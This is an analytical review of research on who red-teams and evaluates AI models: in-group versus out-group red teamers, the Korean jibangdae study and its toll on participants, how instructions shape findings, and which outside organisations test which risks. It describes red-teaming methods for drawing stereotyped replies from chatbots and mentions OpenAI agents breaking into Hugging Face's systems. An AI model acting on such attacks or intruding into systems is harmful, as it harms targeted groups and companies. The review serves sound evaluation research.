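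Demographic labels only weakly predicted how any one person would rate a conversation. Adding combinations of traits to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained by its general factors only from 28.1% to 29.7%. Those factors include the batch a conversation came from, which made more difference than any demographic trait.

An in-house trust and safety expert also labeled each of the 350 conversations, and other experts checked the labels. The expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert saw a problem, and in 4% only the majority did. These figures don't establish that experts notice more, because a majority vote ignores any objection that fewer than half the raters share. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels may partly reflect how well a reply fits the company's policy.

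Later studies examined similar questions using AI-generated pictures. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) covers 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) includes a picture generated from the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Some groups, such as South Asian millennial men, rated it mostly harmless, while others, such as White Generation X men, gave it the worst possible score. Another picture in the same paper had only 25 raters, so a narrowly defined group's score may be the opinion of one or two people.

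All of these people rated material that someone else had produced. Their answers can help a developer decide who should sit on a judging panel, but they don't show who would have found the problems.

### STAR: matching red teamers to the groups they target

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested both using STAR ("SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming"), a method from Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, and 286 people judged the results. Many did both jobs, and all lived in the United States.

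For each conversation, a program wrote a brief that specified a safety rule to try to break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The red teamer then chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the brief also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group (the in-group) carried out half of the attacks on it, and other people (the out-group) carried out the rest.

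Two annotators then rated whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained why. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the annotators usually belonged to the targeted group. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave their own rating. The researchers kept all three ratings instead of averaging them.

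To see whether matching made a difference, they also had out-group annotators rate some of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes.

| Measure | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator says the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Annotator says the model broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Red teamer gets the model to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
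| Red teamer gets the model to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups didn't really differ. Only the gap in judging hate speech is convincing. For both rules together, in-group annotators reported a violation in 45% of cases and out-group annotators in 39%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 30%, which would make the gap more than twice as large, but its tables give 38% or 39%.)

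Even the hate speech result calls for some caution. Only 17% of these conversations had ratings from both groups, so some of the gap could come from differences in the conversations they rated. The test also appears to treat every rating as independent, although many came from the same people.

The annotators' explanations suggest that the two groups noticed different things. In-group annotators more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Out-group annotators more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and were more willing to accept a disclaimer. A mixed panel would catch more of both kinds of problem, if it acted on objections from a minority of its members. Other disagreements, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it, had little to do with background. A clearer rule would settle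 that question better than a more varied panel.

The results for red teamers are the most direct evidence on discovery, and they give no sign that members of a group are better at drawing out hatred or stereotypes about it. But the briefs may have hidden an advantage by telling every red teamer which rule to break and which group to target, so nobody benefited from knowing where to look. The success rate also measures how often attacks worked, not how many different problems they exposed. In-group red teamers could succeed no more often than others and still find problems that others would have missed.

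### Red teaming by the targets of a stereotype

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied what red teamers who belong to a stereotyped group do, and how the work affects them. The participants were 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and often assume that people who attended them are less able. Employers may screen these people out, and the prejudice extends to dating and marriage. Many people consider this judgement fair because admission supposedly depends on effort alone.

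The researchers gave the participants a 20-minute lesson and optional templates. Each participant then spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful replies about *jibangdae*, and recorded and rated every attempt. The participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful, 16 as failed, and 14 as ambiguous.

The researchers counted 139 instances of harmful behaviour in the replies and 41 of protective behaviour, such as disagreeing with a prejudiced remark. The most common problem, with 35 instances, was assuming that regional universities are inferior. In 17 cases, the chatbot added prejudices that the participant hadn't supplied. Participants also objected to replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it through their own efforts. An outsider might have read these replies as sensible careers advice.

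Participants thought their experience helped. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and based a scenario on that. Others said they knew to press further when they felt a familiar unease. Kim and colleagues conclude that the participants turned their experience of discrimination into expertise.

This is plausible, but the study had no out-group for comparison. A graduate of a top university in Seoul, who may well have heard these prejudices from people who hold them, might have done just as well with the same templates. Participants also improved quickly after their first success, so practice explains some of their results. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49), but they also decided what counted as a success. And because the researchers told participants which stereotype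 to look for, the study can't show whether they would have thought of it themselves. Researchers at Korean universities chose to test for it. A team elsewhere might never have heard of *jibangdae*, so local knowledge may have mattered most in deciding what to test, before the red teaming began.

The evidence of psychological harm is stronger, because the researchers used established questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose with an effect size of 1.08, where 0.8 or more usually counts as large, and negative feelings rose with an effect size of 1.0. Participants also became more conscious of being stigmatised (0.71). They thought less well of their group's standing and their place in it, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and the study tested many outcomes. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not measurably change.

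Five of the 20 had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. These included a pounding heartbeat, shame, and starting to accept what the chatbot said about them. One participant said a chatbot's words hurt more because "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me." Even a man whose attempts all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly presented himself as inferior to get the chatbot to agree.

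Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Many were proud of their results and felt they were protecting other people from the same treatment. One said that reading the replies made her sad about her own situation, but that she was also proud of a complete success.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of being insulted about one's own background from the effect of a tiring and unpleasant task. It also had no long-term follow-up, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted. The researchers screened out seven volunteers with signs of trauma, watched for distress throughout, offered a guided meditation, and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. A company that recruited people without these precautions might do more harm. By contrast, Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 generally enjoyed their work, but they could choose topics they felt able to handle.

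Kim and colleagues suggest counting good replies as results, so that participants can succeed without being insulted by a chatbot. This would also give the developer useful data, since participants complained that the chatbots discriminated in many ways but repeated the same few safe answers. They also want participants to learn beforehand how chatbots pick up prejudice from their training data, which might make the replies sound less authoritative.

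A developer could try to avoid the burden on people by having an AI act as the red teamer. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes an automated system that writes attacks in the character of invented people. When it used only personas of ordinary users, its attacks were more varied than those of the standard program but succeeded less often. Its developers warn that the personas fall far short of real expertise and experience. They also warn that the personas are sometimes stereotypes themselves, which is a serious drawback in a test for stereotypes.

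### How instructions shape what red teamers find

The instructions given to red teamers can produce differences in what they find that look like effects of background. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them using people and the rest automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and defined it in detail.

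They then ran an experiment with AI agents instead of people as the red teamers. They started with the instructions from five red-teaming exercises done by people, including Anthropic's from 2022 and the Korean study. An AI rewrote each set nine ways, each naming one of three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same AI wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another AI judged the 20,812 usable results.

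The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the model under test did. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

Other features of the instructions were associated with success. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). These results are weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't vary examples and definitions separately. Each came as part of one of the five original texts, so something else in those texts could be responsible. The effect of detail was small and depended on the kind of harm. More specific instructions led to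 fewer successes for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but the most specific instructions led to the most successes for psychological harm.

Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker and then as the target. People may respond differently, because language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording, while a human expert might ignore a badly written brief. The researchers present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not a substitute for them. Because they held the evaluator's expertise fixed, the experiment can't show whether background matters more or less than instructions.

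In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues used software to group conversations from several human red-teaming exercises by theme, which allows a rough comparison. About 25% of the STAR conversations fell into a group about gender and race bias, mostly concerning women, compared with 4% of those from Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 1% of STAR's conversations and 21% of Anthropic's. STAR often instructed its red teamers to look for stereotypes, which probably explains much of the gap, though the two exercises also used different red teamers and models.

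### Separating instructions from background

Suppose a developer asks engineers to find anything wrong with a chatbot, and asks clinicians to find dangerous medical advice. The clinicians report 12 medical problems and the engineers report four. The developer may conclude that clinicians are three times as good at finding medical problems, but it has changed the instructions as well as the people. To separate the two, it has to give both briefs to both groups. Here are some invented results:

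| | Open brief | Medical brief |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4 medical problems | 10 medical problems |
| Clinicians | 6 medical problems | 12 medical problems |

In this example, evaluators find six more problems with the medical brief, whatever their background, and being a clinician adds only two. The developer could get most of the benefit by rewriting the engineers' instructions. If clinicians instead found 11 problems with the open brief and 12 with the medical one, while engineers found four and five, nearly all of the difference would come from background.

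Alternatively, engineers might go from four to 11 with the medical brief, while clinicians found about 11 with either brief. The medical brief would then be a good substitute for a clinician's knowledge. But somebody would have to know enough medicine to write it, so the developer might still need a clinician at an earlier stage.

Researchers can't assign people a profession or an ethnicity, but they can randomly assign the brief within each group. Everyone should test the same version of the model, with the same time, pay and introduction to chatbots. The judges should come from both backgrounds and not know who found what. The researchers should count distinct problems as well as successful attacks, since ten different problems are more useful than ten versions of one. They also need many people in each group, because if the results are as lopsided as Anthropic's in 2022, one or two prolific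 red teamers could make their whole profession seem better at finding problems than it is.

STAR comes closest to this design, because in-group and out-group red teamers worked from the same kind of brief. But it had no open brief, so it can't show what people would have chosen to look for, which is the part of discovery where background seems most likely to matter.

### Comparing professions

Experiments that vary profession or academic discipline are rarer than those that vary demographics. One reason may be that computer scientists seldom red team with experts from other fields. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), none of the 22 people interviewed had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming language models, though some thought it would help.

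The main exception is a Google study, *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked physicians and health equity experts, who study unfair differences in health between groups, to look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical model. Which group reported more bias depended on the questions. On a mixture of 240 ordinary and deliberately difficult questions, the equity experts reported bias in 22.0% of ratings and the physicians in 7.8%. On a larger collection of difficult questions, the rates did not clearly differ (12.6% for the equity experts and 14.1% for the physicians). On ordinary health searches, the physicians reported more bias.

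Members of the public also rated the 240 answers, and they reported more bias than either group of professionals. They may have noticed things that the professionals overlooked, or they may have reported bias when they weren't sure. Pfohl and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no correct answers to check the ratings against.

They came closest with nine questions that an earlier study had used to test for racial misconceptions in medicine. In one answer, the model repeated the false belief that Black and White patients have skin of different thickness. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. In this case, adding raters would have helped more than varying their backgrounds. If each rater has a one-in-five chance of noticing such an error, and one objection is enough to flag it, a panel of two will miss it 64% of the time and a panel of five 33%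 of the time, whatever their mix of professions.

The instructions also seem to have affected what raters found. In an earlier study of the same model, raters answered a single question about demographic bias. Pfohl and colleagues gave their raters a form covering six kinds of bias, and those raters reported substantially more bias. The form covered only bias, not other aspects of quality, so some raters may have marked an answer as biased when it was merely poor.

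*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop where participants looked for harmful answers themselves instead of judging answers they were given. The 46 participants, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, spent about two hours testing four models and found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. In one case, GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement for a patient whose symptoms pointed to other problems, probably sciatica or an inflamed knee. Recognising that error takes clinical knowledge. In another, a participant supplied the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described how much straighter the spine had become. Anyone who knew the images were identical could see the mistake, though perhaps only a clinician would have thought of the test.

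Balazadeh and colleagues say that clinicians help identify problems that developers might not recognise. The knee example supports this, but we can't tell from the workshop how much the clinicians added, because every team had at least one. The organisers could have made a useful comparison with little extra work by leaving clinicians out of a few teams and then asking clinicians to judge all the results without knowing which team had produced them.

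Some evidence suggests that lay people's judgement of technical dangers is unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters' harm scores for the same dangerous content differed by as much as 100 points when only the wording changed. The paper recommends checking non-experts' ratings against experts' to find the subjects on which non-experts don't know enough to judge. That is a good reason to have a chemist or a security specialist review the results, but it doesn't show that these specialists would discover more. Developers and their critics both have opinions about who would do better, but no published experiment appears to have compared, for example, biologists with machine learning researchers in searching a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

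## Counts of who evaluates which risks

Researchers can count who currently tests for which risks, even without an experiment that compares professions. If hardly anyone outside the developers tests for a certain harm, people who understand that harm are an obvious group to bring in, although a count can't show how well they would test for it.

### Red teams and outside access before 2025

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises found through public reports and news stories. Developers ran five of them. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested Gopher, and Anthropic tested each of its first two Claude models. The sixth was a public event at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Some organisers handpicked experts in subjects such as national security, healthcare and law. Others recruited a crowd, online or at the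 event, or used language models to attack the model being tested.

The experts usually had few limits on their time or computing power, and sometimes got a version of the model without safeguards. The crowds had limited time and tended to stick to risks where attacks were easy, so they may not have tested the harder ones. The automated exercises relied on a program to recognise offensive replies, trained on existing datasets that cover only some kinds of offence.

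Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of team and its resources can bias which risks an exercise covers. That seems right, but in these cases the experts, who explored risks in more depth than the crowds did, also had more time, so we can't tell how much of that depth came from their knowledge. Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to record who was on the team, why they chose those people, and what blind spots the team might have. If developers published this, anyone could count evaluators by discipline. At the time, the organisers of only three of the six exercises had published even examples of the harmful behaviour they found.

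Outside organisations rarely had access to a model before its release. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but over roughly the next year there was no public sign that it got early access to any other model. Google DeepMind gave a small set of outside groups several weeks of access to Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. The groups included academics and civil society organisations, and some worked on it full time while others spent one to three days a week.

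Simple counts of evaluators are misleading because they give each evaluator equal weight, regardless of effort. An outside expert red teaming a model in this period might spend about ten hours on it, while an organisation like METR might spend around 10,000 hours developing a set of tests.

Access has since improved, at least for METR. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least five evaluations that it carried out in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic between April 2025 and September 2026. METR also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement, which is possible because anyone can download those models.

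### Outside evaluators of recent models

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped evaluate. These evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

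A smaller tally, drawn from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), can show which risks these outsiders test for. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. It compares the safety practices of nine developers and records which outside organisations tested each developer's main model before release. Four developers named at least one such organisation.

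| Risk | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | None named | SecureBio, US CAISI | Tested | SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
| Cyberattacks | UK AISI | Irregular, US CAISI, UK AISI | Tested | Irregular |
| Deception and loss of control | UK AISI | Apollo Research, METR | Tested | Apollo Research |
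| Getting past the model's safeguards | None named | None named | None named | Scale AI, Handshake AI |
| Manipulation of people | None named | None named | Tested | None named |
| Bias, privacy, mental health | None named | None named | None named | None named |

US CAISI and UK AISI are government AI testing institutes. Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but the index doesn't match them to particular risks. METR's work for OpenAI was not directly about GPT-5.5.

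The four developers named 13 organisations, which form 18 pairings of organisation and developer. Apollo Research tested models for three of the developers, and UK AISI, SecureBio and Irregular each tested models for two, so these four organisations account for half of the pairings. Most of the 13 are American or British, and Irregular began in Israel. None appears to be African, Latin American, Indian or Chinese.

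Evaluators concentrate on a few extreme risks, much as the six on the 2023 list did, and still nobody tests for concentrated power. The closest entry to a social harm is in Google DeepMind's column, where outside testers looked at radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy as part of the work on manipulation.

The tally gives little information about evaluators' disciplines, because the index doesn't record anyone's training. Five of the organisations worked on biological risks for OpenAI or Meta and presumably employ biologists, but the people they assigned to that work could have been virologists, software engineers or both.

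It also omits the 80 or more experts who helped OpenAI write its mental health benchmark, and Transluce, because its study of users in crisis was not a test carried out by agreement before one of these releases. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and all four developers have released newer models since. METR's partnership with Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 came too late to be included.

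The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) made the same comparison seven months earlier, which allows a rough check on the trend. These four developers then named nine outside organisations between them, so the total has since risen by four. All of the increase came from Meta, which mentioned no outside testers for Llama 4 and named eight for Muse Spark. Without Meta, the total would have fallen to eight. OpenAI's list shrank from nine names for GPT-5 to six for GPT-5.5. One of those dropped was Microsoft's red team, which had tested GPT-5 for psychosocial harms.

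Of the other five developers in the 2026 index, Z.ai reported that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The institute found no public mention of such testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI's system card doesn't specify any. Z.ai had previously reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry, tested an earlier model. The academy was the only Chinese evaluator in either edition of the index.

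### Outside evaluators of social harms

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, counted evaluations of seven social harms and costs, most of which are missing from the tally above. They left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI because those covered other kinds of risk, such as biosecurity. They gathered 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later papers, leaderboards and other sources. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and the other 20 contained developers' results for both their own models and other companies' models. The developers included universities, nonprofits and government laboratories as well as the frontier companies.

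For each harm, Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a source gave:

- 0 if it didn't report an evaluation.
- 1 for a vague statement, such as "We check for X".
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, such as a score on a named test.
- 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation and put its results in context.

The scale is adjusted for environmental and financial costs, where a developer might report the hardware it used instead of a test score. Two people independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them, so the scores are fairly reliable. But they measure how much detail a developer reported rather than how good its tests were, so a developer that carefully described a bad test could get a 3.

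| Harm or cost | Developers' release reports that cover it (of 186) | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

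An outside result is one model's result from one source, so a paper that tested 20 models for bias counts as 20 results. Even so, having more evaluators has not spread attention evenly across the harms. About half of the outside results concern sensitive content, which is also the subject that developers cover most often.

Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average and developers' own scored 0.77, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. A release report gets a zero for every harm it leaves out. An outside study was included only because it tested for one of the harms, so it could hardly score zero on that one. Release reports average 0.56 with the zeros included and about 1.7 if we count only the harms they cover. (The published 0.77 also seems to include developers' later studies.) Outside evaluators do give more detail, but developers' bigger failing is that they often report nothing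 about a harm.

Developers' reporting on some harms has also declined. The yearly average for environmental costs, combined from quarterly scores, fell from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in the first nine months of 2025. The average for bias fell from 0.94 to 0.57 over the same period, though it recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 averages rest on only 17 reports, and some of the fall could be due to new developers that never reported much. But Reuel and colleagues found the same trend within individual companies. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

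Outsiders can't fill some of the gaps. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much computing power training used, or how many people labelled the data and in which countries. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some companies renting out computing power won't even reveal a data centre's zip code, which makes it hard to work out the environmental impact of the electricity.

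Working conditions may be a partial exception. A data labeller knows what the job pays and what it is like to read abusive material all day, and could describe this to a researcher without the developer's help. This is a clear case where life experience could supply evidence that technical skill can't. Reuel and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, so they would have missed accounts in newspapers or trade union reports. An interviewee from a nonprofit developer told them that the field needs ways for "nontechnical stakeholders to translate their experiences".

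Outsiders also evaluate American models the most, followed by Chinese ones, and Reuel and colleagues think that popularity explains this. Studying the most widely used models makes sense, but a model that is popular only in a smaller country may escape scrutiny, and the people best placed to test it probably live there.

### Developers' reasons for not reporting

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers in September 2025 to find out why developers report so little. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies that didn't want to look bad reported nothing.

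Several interviewees said that developers take sensitive content more seriously because an offensive reply can embarrass the company and its business customers. Sensitive content is also easier to measure. Interviewees complained that most of the other harms have no good tests and that designing such tests takes a long time. One interviewee from a nonprofit said the organization lacked the staff.

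Reuel and colleagues distinguish between harms that developers can't easily measure, such as privacy harms, and those they have chosen to neglect. They put environmental impact in the second group, since developers used to report it. I find this convincing, because measuring it can't have become harder since 2022. I am less sure about bias, because companies may have lost interest but may also have decided that the old tests were poor. One interviewee said bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it.

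Ten interviewees can't represent the industry, and Reuel and colleagues had particular trouble recruiting people outside Europe and North America. Still, the interviewees had little reason to invent unflattering motives for their own companies.

### Interpreting a gap

A blank in one of these tables may mean only that nobody published the test. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't name them, so a count of named evaluators leaves them out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, sometimes including government ones, prefer not to publish their full findings. A blank may also mean that the test covered an earlier model. The institute found no controlled trials of whether people could do more harm with AI's help for any of the nine main models in its 2026 index. However, Anthropic had run two such trials on Claude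 Opus 4.6, the predecessor of its model in the index.

When a test really is missing, the remedy depends on the reason. If nobody is interested in a harm, bringing in people who care about it should help. If people are interested but can't afford the work, they need funding. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation, so a lack of results from those places doesn't mean people there don't care. If the obstacle is access, new recruits and grants won't help much until the developer provides it. For example, even a well-funded sociologist can't measure the electricity use of a data centre whose location is secret.

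Counts alone can't separate these causes. The number of outside results on working conditions would be zero whether researchers lacked interest, money or information. The interviews suggest that lack of information is a large part of the problem, but they were with developers, not with the researchers who might have done the work.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

A wider range of evaluators would do little to reduce risk if developers ignored what they found. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to evaluators' findings. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

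Many findings didn't call for a response, for example because they were reassuring or didn't concern an identifiable model. Casper and colleagues identified 211 that reported a credible safety hazard in a particular model or developer, using the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. Of these, 179 met the criteria the team had set in advance for significant risk.

Casper and colleagues found no adequate public response for 154 of the 179 (86%). For a response to count as adequate, the company had to document a specific and proportionate step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly connect it to the finding. A general promise to take safety seriously would not qualify. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

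The 86% is best read as a measure of how often the public can't see that an outside evaluation made a difference, not how often companies did nothing. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or credited the fix to its own staff, would fail the test. Companies have reasons to do this, since by responding publicly they admit that the model was dangerous and may show attackers where to look. A company could also pass by announcing a safeguard that doesn't work very well.

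The choice of hazards also matters for diversity. Developers' safety frameworks mostly cover extreme risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so many findings about bias or harm to mental health were probably not among the 179. Companies might respond better to those findings, because an offensive reply is embarrassing and often easy to fix, or they might respond worse, because no framework commits them to do anything.

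Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to a finding and checking the remedy. Evaluators could already do some of this checking by repeating their original test after each model update to see whether the hazard was still there, even when the developer had announced nothing.

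## Surveys and interviews about what keeps people out

Several groups of researchers have surveyed or interviewed evaluators about the obstacles in their work, which can't be learned from counts of how many outsiders test for each risk.

The broadest survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), came out a few months before ChatGPT. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved auditing algorithms, such as the programs that employers use to screen job applicants. They sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations and got 152 replies, 56 from people who had taken part in an audit. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems.

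Two later interview studies are about generative AI. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people who did red teaming in China or worked closely with it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with people in eight countries who build or reuse collections of prompts for attacking language models.

| Study | Participants | How the researchers found them |
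|---|---|---|
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | 152 survey replies and 10 interviews | Contacts at organisations they had identified |
| Rismani and colleagues | 30 interviews, with 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers | Their own networks, conference records and referrals from interviewees |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 interviews, two of them with women | LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then referrals |
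| *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* | 22 interviews, 15 of them with PhD students | Public datasets, starting with the most downloaded and cited; 76 people invited |

Nearly all of the people in these studies had already entered the field, so none of the samples include someone who gave up after a developer ignored their email. If a security check turned away every foreign applicant, a survey of working evaluators would contain no complaints about it. The studies are therefore better evidence of what makes evaluation difficult than of what stops people from starting. The samples also lean towards rich countries and English speakers. Costanza-Chock and colleagues received 90 replies from the United States but only one each from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America.

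### The cost of testing

In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest barriers. These barriers partly overlap, because a company also has to pay to fix any problems the audit finds, and so might refuse even a free audit. An internal audit lead at a social media company said that firms avoid investigating their own data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it.

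Developers and evaluators rarely publish what a frontier evaluation costs, but the hours worked give some idea. At an assumed $100 an hour, an outside expert's ten hours of red teaming would cost $1,000, and the 10,000 hours that an organisation like METR might put into a set of tests would cost $1 million, excluding computing. The only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took three researchers six days, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). At the same rate, that is roughly $14,000. Many university departments could afford that much, but few patients' charities could afford $1 million for a set of tests.

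Computing is a separate expense. For *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied the public records of 12 African evaluation projects, all of which depended on temporary resources of some kind. AfroBench, which tests models in 64 African languages, ran on credits from two providers, and IrokoBench, a similar project, had to combine five short-term sources. Credits expire, so a team may be unable to repeat its tests when a new model comes out.

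The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records several suggestions for reducing or covering the cost, made by speakers at a US workshop in June 2024. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind proposed looking for cheaper tests that could substitute for expensive ones. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed out that public red-teaming events use fewer resources than red teaming by experts. Daniel Ho of Stanford wanted every development budget to include money for evaluation, with more for riskier systems. This would help outsiders only if developers had to spend some of the money outside the company.

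Some developers and cloud companies already give researchers free credits. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much such resources can achieve. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the size of each network, the number of queries it could send to a model, and its access to the model's internals. More queries and a larger network helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Internal access helped most in detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different question. A grant might therefore be enough for an outsider to test for bias, but not to check whether the developer is cheating. The models in both tests were small classifiers, so the results could differ for a frontier model.

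### Pay and status

Some evaluators are unpaid. SAfriSenti, a South African project that tests how well models recognise sentiment in local languages, had no outside funding and relied on volunteers to label its data. Adan and colleagues count it among the most independent of the 12 projects, but relying on volunteers limited its size. It also limits who can take part, since someone with two jobs can't easily spend evenings labelling text.

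The interviews in China show a related problem with status. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Nobody in the sample was over 35, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Jobs like these are open to students but are unlikely to attract a nurse or lawyer with 20 years' experience.

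A team can also become more varied for bad reasons, even when a count by gender makes the change look like progress. One woman told Ren and colleagues that her company had gradually moved its checks for AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who found the work distressing had left or changed jobs, and managers thought women were less likely to quit.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends making red teamers' employment less precarious, mainly to protect their mental health. Secure, paid work would probably also attract a wider range of people, but nobody appears to have tested this. Paying by the task, as Anthropic did in 2022, can encourage red teamers to submit near-identical attacks, while an hourly rate would give them more reason to follow up an unusual reply.

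### Technical skills and tools

The 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* all had a background in computer science, and this affected how they understood red teaming. Twenty of them treated it as a search through an enormous number of prompts for the ones that make a model fail. Success in such a search means finding many failures efficiently. By that standard, a social worker who knows one revealing question to ask a chatbot would seem to contribute little, even though they may have found something important.

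One interviewee said that red teaming could naturally involve scholars from the humanities and social sciences, who are "more sensitive to certain ideas" than computer scientists. But he also said he didn't much like research on rewriting prompts, because it contributed little to the technology. Those scholars could probably help most with that kind of research.

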